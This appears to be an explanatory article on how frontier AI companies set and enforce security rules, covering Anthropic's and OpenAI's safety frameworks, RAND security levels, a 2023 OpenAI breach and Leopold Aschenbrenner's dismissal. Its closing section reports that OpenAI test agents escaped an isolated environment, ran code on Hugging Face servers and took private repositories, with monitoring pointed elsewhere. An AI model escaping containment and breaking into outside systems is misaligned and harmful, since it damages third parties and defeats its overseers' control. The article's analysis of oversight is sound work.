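Executives find it easier to refuse a security request when a deadline is close, so a company can try to set its security requirements in advance. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which safeguards it must have before training or releasing models of a given capability. Some of these safeguards are security measures, so the rules may require the company to hold back a finished model because its weights are too easy to steal.

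Security requirements have delayed work, including some of OpenAI's work on Astra in August 2026. But at both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether the company has met its own requirements and heavily influence what those requirements are.

### From a test result to a rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a good example of how a test result can turn into a security requirement, because Anthropic spelled out who acted at each step. Under version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the process went as follows:

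1. Staff tested whether a model was safely below certain capability thresholds, the points at which Anthropic's existing safeguards would no longer be enough. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the model was far enough below. If Anthropic could not show that it was, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

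2. Crossing the threshold made a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) mandatory. The security part aimed to protect model weights from most attackers. It called for access controls, monitoring and independent testing, and Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could accept a quicker substitute that gave the same protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network.

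3. Staff wrote a report arguing that the safeguards met the standard, and the same two people made the final decision. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need their approval.

4. If Anthropic could neither meet the security standard nor find an adequate substitute, it had to delete the model's weights. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until the standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need such drastic measures rarely.

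The first step helps security staff because they don't have to prove that a model is dangerous before the stronger rules apply. But the CISO has no vote at any step. Security staff presumably wrote much of the evidence about security, and a chief executive could still certify that the company met a standard after the CISO had said in writing that it did not, though he would find it awkward.

### RAND's five security levels

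People can disagree about what "most attackers" means. A 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gives a more exact standard by defining five security levels for model weights. Other RAND researchers published separate levels for algorithmic secrets in 2026.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
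| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

An attacker at the fourth level has ten times the people and money of one at the third, and usually has government backing. Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

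Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3. It covered criminal gangs, corporate spies, terrorists, and state hackers running broad, untargeted campaigns. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It also excluded some insiders, whom RAND includes at SL3.

Neither Anthropic, in its July 2026 policy, nor OpenAI, in its August 2026 posts on Astra, claims to have reached a particular RAND security level. The FAR.AI speaker's estimate of somewhere between SL2 and SL3 is one person's judgement. So there is little public evidence that any of these companies could keep its weights from a determined intelligence agency.

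### The insiders whom Anthropic left out

Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule that out. It had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days earlier.

The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 also excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights, though Anthropic still had to guard against employees without such access.

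The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The weapons threshold concerns a world in which many people can use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a jailbreak (prompting a model in a way that defeats its safeguards) was more likely than theft to bring this about, and that the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much.

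This argument is only partly convincing. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model, which is the situation Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic's stronger point is that few employees could do this. But each of them could do it far more easily than an outsider.

The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to certify that it had met it. Outsiders can't know whether the company would have met the earlier wording, but if it would have, there was no urgent need to change the wording that week. Anthropic called the revision minor, and its explanation was about which protections the risk justified, not which ones it was able to build.

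Anthropic had planned controls on the insiders it left out of the standard. Its policy page lists plans from October 2024, which it describes as non-binding, to give employees only temporary access to model weights, after they provided a justification and a colleague approved (Anthropic, 2026). The company also planned to plant fake weights as a trap. The revision changed the claim that the chief executive had to certify, so a security engineer who wanted stronger controls on colleagues handling weights before the launch could no longer argue that the policy required those controls.

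### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In earlier versions, the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, this included a commitment to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready.

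Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it sets public goals, which it grades but does not treat as hard commitments. Most of the stronger security measures are recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, but it does not promise to reach that level on its own.

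Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must delay until it matches them. If a competitor is close behind and careless, the policy does not require a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing.

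The rule is therefore weakest in a close race, when executives are under the most pressure to overrule their security staff.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its old promise is that a pause by one company may make the world less safe. If careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. These are serious arguments, and under the old promise a company that can't reach SL4 for several years might have to pause for that long.

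However, the argument about careless competitors is weaker for security than for other safeguards. A company that spends a month making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests gives its rivals a month to gain on it. Spending the month protecting its weights has the same drawback, but it also makes it less likely that a rival will steal the model, which could erase a narrow lead.

The new policy also removes a written consequence that security staff could have cited under the old one if they believed the company had missed its standard. An Anthropic employee, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied to objections of this kind that the company could always revise the policy, and that its text had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is true, and it means the old promise was weaker than it sounded, but an executive who wanted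 to break it would still have had to change a public document and explain why.

Other new rules strengthen oversight. When Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trust must now explicitly approve the risk report. The 2025 policy only required Anthropic to tell them about the decision. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but it decided that some of the material was too sensitive, which reduced the number of people who could check its reasoning.

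### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model that reaches the High threshold might automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, while one that reaches Critical might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

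OpenAI requires security controls for a High model during development, not just before release. Employees may access only what their jobs require, changes to critical infrastructure need approval from more than one person, staff must be on call at all hours to respond to incidents, and independent auditors must check the controls. Unlike Anthropic in its ASL-3 standard, OpenAI does not list which attackers these controls should stop. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the section consists mostly of security principles and themes. As a result, a security engineer and a head of research who disagree about a control can both sincerely claim to be following the principle of least privilege.

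OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it hadn't yet written that standard, but it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The people who make these decisions are mostly executives or their appointees:

- Staff test the model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company whom OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms.
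- The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation.
- The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
- The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it.

OpenAI wrote that its advisory group cannot "filibuster", because the leadership can decide without it. A security official who sits on the group can therefore influence the decision but not veto it.

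OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

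### Astra

Astra was OpenAI's first real test of the Critical rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. That uncertainty was enough to trigger stronger safeguards, as it was for Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI required isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its Astra model. It paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI, some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused until staff moved them to more secure environments.

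The security requirement stopped work on a valuable model, but it is less clear how much of this was due to the framework. The company had already paused other work because of the Hugging Face incident, and executives who had just seen one model break into another company needed little persuading to contain a more capable one.

OpenAI also wrote the standard as it went along. It had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI specified the new requirements, decided which workloads met them, and let those workloads continue. This is consistent with the rule's wording, which makes the halt depend on whether OpenAI has *specified* an adequate standard. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during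 development, but OpenAI judges whether they do.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and released it two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The company limited access to the most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

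Less than a month passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI's engineers may have worked very quickly on a company-wide priority, or OpenAI may have written a standard it could meet in time. The public record doesn't show which, because no outside assessor has published a finding that Astra's security met a fixed standard, such as a RAND level.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies had published frameworks by 2025, though the details may have changed since. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google says that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. Corporate governance bodies sign off. Meta's Frontier AI Framework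 of 2025 commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk level, and to protect it from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Senior leaders make the decision, and the commercial condition would let an executive turn down almost any expensive control. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 aims to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models, which is no higher than SL3. The company planned to assign "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

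### Do security staff gain the right to stop anything?

None of these frameworks gives security staff the authority to stop a model from being trained or released. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, with duties that include approving decisions to develop or deploy models. Because the chief executive and the officer decide together, the officer can presumably refuse. But the policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, and the company can designate an employee from outside security as the officer.

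The companies also differ in how easily executives can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides, although the board may reverse the decision. Anthropic's process is harder to abuse, but its board approved both the policy that left out insiders and the one that dropped the promise to pause.

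The law now makes it somewhat harder for a company to ignore its published framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, and to publish any significant change along with a justification. A company can still weaken a security requirement, but it risks a penalty if executives disregard one that remains in the framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

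Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on how its models may be used. It presents this only as a recommendation for the industry. Somebody would have to run those controls and refuse the chief executive's requests, and no company has publicly given its security staff that job.

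For everyday disputes, the smaller rules in a framework may be more useful than the rules about halting development. Suppose the engineer who wants to cut a research cluster's internet connection works at OpenAI, and the cluster runs Astra. The August requirements already restrict network access for that work, so she only has to show that the cluster doesn't comply, rather than persuade the head of research that the connection is dangerous. If the cluster runs a much weaker model, those requirements might not apply, and she would have to persuade the head of research after all. She would be in a better position if her company had adopted a control from Anthropic's 2024 plans, which would require the security team to review every infrastructure change, because the researchers would have had to come to her before they opened the connection.

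## What happened after OpenAI's 2023 breach, and why was Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed?

In one of the best-known break-ins at a frontier AI company, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details about the design of its technology, rather than the model weights that published frameworks mostly protect. OpenAI did not tell the public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who joined the company that year, wrote a memo arguing that its security was far too weak, and OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

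News reports have presented the breach as the cause of the memo, but the dates make this doubtful. Aschenbrenner presents the memo as a cause of his dismissal. There is more evidence for this second claim, but most of it is his own testimony.

### The breach

The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), two people familiar with the incident said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, so the theft involved algorithmic secrets but no model weights.

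Executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country's security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of nothing that linked him to another state. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. A newspaper first reported the breach 15 months after the meeting.

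Whether customers lost data helps determine whether a company should warn them, but it has little bearing on how much harm stolen designs could do. The other reason holds only if the executives judged the hacker correctly, and the two sources did not explain how the executives reached that judgement. A hacker working alone can also sell what he takes. The FBI was probably better able than OpenAI to investigate whether a foreign government was behind the intrusion, and OpenAI could have told the FBI without making the breach public. So keeping the breach out of the news is easier to defend than not calling the FBI.

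Some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way, and some questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. This theft was probably not very dangerous. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that the AI of the time was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else owned her company's latest technology. Stolen methods also go out of date. Up to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, it would have halved almost twice between the April meeting and the newspaper story. The employees had more reason to worry about the future, because the same weaknesses might still exist when OpenAI had more dangerous technology to lose.

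Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the reporters that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. They did not report whether he or his team had wanted to call the FBI. Executives made the decision, but it isn't clear that they overruled anyone.

### Would OpenAI have to report it today?

Under the two American state laws on frontier AI, almost certainly not. The first is the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act and took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

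- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" model weights that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, for example a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that causes more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

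The 2023 hacker did not access any model weights, and nobody has reported any injury. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI would not have to report even the theft of its best model's weights until someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. Legislators added the injury condition by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer.

New York's law went through a similar change. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 would have required a company to report the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's four-part definition almost word for word. Neither version mentions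 algorithmic secrets. The amended act also does not treat a fall in a company's share value as property damage when defining a catastrophic incident, so OpenAI's own financial loss after a theft would not count.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they decide that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this with California's 15 days. A large developer that fails to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another legal summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

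A narrow definition has some merit, because a regulator who received a report every time an employee opened a folder of model weights without permission might miss the serious cases of unauthorized access. But legislators could have dealt with this by requiring reports only when someone had copied the weights out of the company.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to covering the 2023 breach. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but companies can use it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 55 of the act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code gives developers five days to report a "serious cybersecurity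 breach" and two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

A stranger reading an AI company's internal research discussions could well count as a serious breach. However, the AI Act regulates models, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in to a discussion forum is a company incident that involved no model. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle this, because it covers the separate duty for high-risk AI systems. The Commission has since issued a reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models, according to MLex (2025), which a company could use if it wanted to report such a breach.

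| Rule | Deadline and recipient | Theft of model weights | A repeat of the 2023 breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | Only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | No duty to report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, Department of Financial Services | Only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | No duty to report |
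| EU code of practice, voluntary | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, AI Office | Probably | Unclear |

The public might not hear about a reportable breach either. California and New York both exempt the companies' reports from their public records laws, and each state will publish only anonymised totals. But an official outside the company would know, and that could have made a difference in 2023. A reporting duty also helps security staff, because executives can't put off a legal deadline to meet a launch date. American security staff still have to rely on persuasion when research secrets are stolen.

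### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. During the events he describes, he worked on the superalignment team and had no security role.

Aschenbrenner says that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later there was what he calls a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and he gathered that the board had "hassled leadership about security".

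The human resources (HR) department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. According to Aschenbrenner, the HR representative told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party and that the memo was unconstructive. He admits he was probably not at his most diplomatic.

Worrying about Chinese state hackers is not racist. A month before the breach became public, Microsoft's president testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used his company's systems to attack federal government networks. American law does not allow OpenAI to refuse to employ people because of their nationality, so HR had a legitimate reason to step in if the memo cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues, but not if it only asked for better access controls. Outsiders can't tell which it did without seeing the memo.

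In the spring of 2024 a company lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that became adversarial. He says the lawyer asked about:

- his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can do;
- the level of security that AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved in it;
- whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company;
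- what he had done in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then lost a struggle with the staff over his return.

OpenAI then spoke to a couple of Aschenbrenner's colleagues and fired him. He says the company had searched all his digital records from his time there and found a leak. In 2023 he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document, for comments, about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He says he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it, and that a link to internal slides did not work for people outside the company. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

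Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to. By his account, the company also objected to his talking with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. He says both kinds of conversation were normal at OpenAI at the time.

He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was, in his words, "the reason this is a firing and not a warning." When Patel asked him to clarify, he said the company meant the warning he had already received for the memo. He was dismissed just before his first equity would have vested. OpenAI still offered him close to $1 million of it if he signed an agreement, and he refused.

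### Was his "major security incident" the 2023 breach?

The New York Times treated the 2023 breach and the incident Aschenbrenner described on the podcast as the same event. It reported that he sent his memo to the board after the breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, went further and wrote that the breach led him to send the memo.

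OpenAI disputed the connection. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company disagreed with Aschenbrenner's description of the incident, which it had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". The full version of the article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser includes this statement, but the shorter version in The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), omits it, so its readers would have had little reason to doubt the connection.

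The known facts of Aschenbrenner's career support OpenAI's dates. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he joined the newly launched superalignment team in 2023, which OpenAI announced in July. Aschenbrenner says the company fired him just before his first equity vested. Equity usually first vests a year after an employee starts, so he probably joined in the late spring or summer of 2023. By then the breach was over, and executives had already told the staff and the board about it.

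Aschenbrenner's own account doesn't fit the breach either. He says the incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo. If he wrote the memo as an employee, a breach from before he joined can't be that incident. He may have learned about the old breach after writing the memo and loosely described it as something that had just happened, and the New York Times may have had sources who said so. But a different incident later in 2023 would fit both his account and OpenAI's dates. A footnote to Patel's transcript slightly supports this explanation. According to the footnote, an earlier link at this point in the transcript led to something other than the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but the footnote doesn't identify the linked item or the actual incident.

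So he more likely than not meant a separate incident that OpenAI has never publicly described. If so, OpenAI's statement about the early 2023 breach is accurate and does not contradict his account. It would also mean OpenAI had at least two serious security incidents in 2023, and the public knows what happened in only one.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's public position is that it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. The Information, a technology news site, reported this first, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. It also reported that OpenAI had fired Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team, and that it was unclear what either man had leaked. Morris later wrote that Aschenbrenner was accused of leaking to journalists, a much more serious charge than sending a document to three researchers. Neither OpenAI's quoted statements nor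 Aschenbrenner's account of the accusation mentions journalists.

OpenAI has denied at least twice that the memo was the reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. After the podcast, according to NDTV, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the concerns he had raised internally and with the board had not caused it. A month later, Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated those concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation".

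In these statements, OpenAI did not deny that HR warned Aschenbrenner for going to the board, or that the warning made his later punishment harsher. It said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work, which might include his account of the warning, but it did not specify which claims. Employers often say little about why they dismissed someone, partly for legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence about the warning is only weak evidence that it happened as he described.

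### The memo, the leak or the board crisis?

The evidence that the memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal is his own statement that OpenAI told him it did. He says the company punished a small offence severely because he already had a warning, which is how disciplinary systems often work. If he were inventing a grievance, he would more likely have claimed that the memo was the only reason. The lawyer's question about how much security AGI needs also suggests that someone was still thinking about the subject.

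However, months passed between the warning and the dismissal. Aschenbrenner also says he was promoted only a few months before he was fired. If the promotion came after the warning, the memo had not ruined his standing with everyone in the company. And he had reasons to prefer the account in which OpenAI punished him for warning about foreign spies, because he was publishing essays on that subject and starting an investment fund.

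The case that he was dismissed for the leak is simpler, because Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent the document. The company could reasonably consider the line about 2027 or 2028 confidential. Aschenbrenner argues that OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon for superalignment. But a public target for solving a safety problem is different from an internal plan that expects AGI by a particular year, which would interest a competitor. Izmailov's dismissal also points towards a leak investigation, because he is not reported to have written a security memo.

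The leak seems too minor to explain the dismissal. Aschenbrenner says he discussed the dismissal with a few dozen former colleagues, who all thought it was insane, though people tend to say such things to a friend who has lost his job. If staff did routinely share safety ideas with outsiders, OpenAI punished him for something it let others do. He also says the company found the document only when it searched his records, in which case the document can't have prompted the search. OpenAI may have been looking for some other leak, but it hasn't said so.

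One allegation against Aschenbrenner doesn't involve the document. Several researchers told Goldman that, at a holiday party, he told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many specialised AI chips OpenAI had. Two people told her they had overheard it. Both Aschenbrenner and Wang deny that it happened. If true, it would make OpenAI's worry about his discretion more reasonable, but Goldman notes that the alleged remark was unrelated to his dismissal.

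The board crisis is the remaining explanation. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a leader of the superalignment team, took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. The Information called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever and noted that the two dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. According to Transformer, Aschenbrenner was also one of very few employees who did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return. He says he thought the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. If the lawyer did ask about his loyalty and his actions during the crisis, the crisis was part of the inquiry, whether or not it contributed to his dismissal.

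Within weeks the superalignment team had broken up. Sutskever left in May, and his co-leader Jan Leike resigned days later, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike's resignation shows that the team and the leadership were on bad terms, but it also weakens the idea of a purge, because OpenAI kept him on until he chose to go, even though he was far more senior than Aschenbrenner and had not signed the letter either.

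These explanations overlap, and much of the argument between Aschenbrenner and OpenAI may be about what counts as causing a dismissal. The memo alone earned him a warning, and by his account the document alone would have earned him another, but together they were enough to get him dismissed. OpenAI could then believe that the memo "did not lead to" his dismissal, because the leak was the offence, while Aschenbrenner could believe that he would have kept his job if he had never written to the board. The crisis may explain why the company was searching his files.

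That is probably close to what happened, but the evidence is thin. Only one person present at the dismissal has described it publicly. The written HR warning would be the most useful document. If it lists sharing the memo with the board as the offence, OpenAI would find it hard to maintain that Aschenbrenner's concerns played no part. If it is mainly about how he spoke to or about colleagues, his account would look much weaker.

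### What the memo changed, and what it cost him

The company's leaders complimented Aschenbrenner on the memo, but after he sent it to directors, they apparently pressed the leaders about security within days. That is a lot of influence for a researcher in his first year, with no security role. It also suggests that taking concerns to directors can help when managers politely agree and do nothing.

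It isn't clear that OpenAI's security improved as a result. Aschenbrenner heard about the board's reaction second-hand and doesn't name any control the company adopted because of it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already locking down their technical operations, but by then OpenAI also had more valuable technology to protect, and there is no evidence connecting the changes to his memo.

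Aschenbrenner received a formal warning for this and, by his account, was dismissed partly for the same reason. He also gave up nearly $1 million.

Patel said in the interview that OpenAI might object that Aschenbrenner went outside the chain of command, but that a board needs information like this to make sure the company follows its mission. Aschenbrenner had gone to the leadership first, although he gave them only a few weeks. A company can reasonably ask an employee to try his managers before writing to a director. But a warning for writing to a director at all would discourage other employees from doing so, and the board would then hear about security mainly from the executives it is supposed to oversee.

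His manner probably made things worse. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that he was willing to annoy his superiors "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". But the same trait could be useful. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, had proposed marking ChatGPT's output so that people could recognise it, and the idea was languishing until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it. A more tactful employee might have avoided the warning, but might also have let the matter drop after receiving compliments.

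A security engineer who ran the systems could have shown the board which accounts had too much access, whereas Aschenbrenner, as a researcher on another team, would have been easier to dismiss as someone who didn't know what controls existed. There is no public record of whether Knight's security team agreed with his memo. If it did, he was raising concerns that the team could not get executives to act on. If it didn't, the board was hearing from an amateur who disagreed with the company's experts, and the leaders had some reason to be annoyed.

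After he left, Aschenbrenner reached a much larger audience. His essays circulated among policymakers and national security officials, according to Goldman, although an AI governance expert told her the ideas were already common wisdom inside the companies. By October 2025 his fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Few people who lose their jobs after a security dispute can expect similar success, so his later career is a poor guide to the risk an ordinary employee takes.

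Aschenbrenner has not said which directors received the memo, or in which month. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats in the November crisis, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, in Fortune (2024). If Aschenbrenner wrote to the board before then, some of the directors who had taken up his concerns may have left by the time the lawyer called him in.

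## What became of the security warnings at OpenAI before July 2026?

Aschenbrenner had warned OpenAI that foreign spies could steal its technology. By 2026 some employees were worried about how little the company monitored its newest models during tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, the public broadcaster KQED reported, and it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which did not yet know its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack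 had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found some Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

### What the employees wrote

Two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives about poor monitoring months before the attack, according to the New York Times story of 29 September 2026 that DT Next reprinted. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to keep the release on time.

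The reporters viewed the employees' emails, as well as messages in which staff asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. This is good evidence that employees gave warnings. The account of what happened next relies more on the employees themselves, who spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to discuss sensitive matters. They say that the company added no further security protocols, and that it dismissed staff questions or acted on them too slowly. The story doesn't make clear whether the reporters read the executives' reply or only heard about it. The exact wording would matter, because the executives could have been refusing to act before that release or refusing to act at all.

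The newspaper did not name the executives, date the emails or say which tests they were about. If the employees were complaining about one test of a product, their emails are only loosely connected to the attack, which was mostly the work of a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If they wanted better monitoring of research in general, they had identified one of the main weaknesses.

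OpenAI's own findings suggest that the warnings were right about the weakness. The company was already monitoring some models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but wrote that it had focused this monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research. It estimated that the monitoring it later installed would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to act on the page, and the estimate is probably generous because OpenAI built the new system after it knew what to look for.

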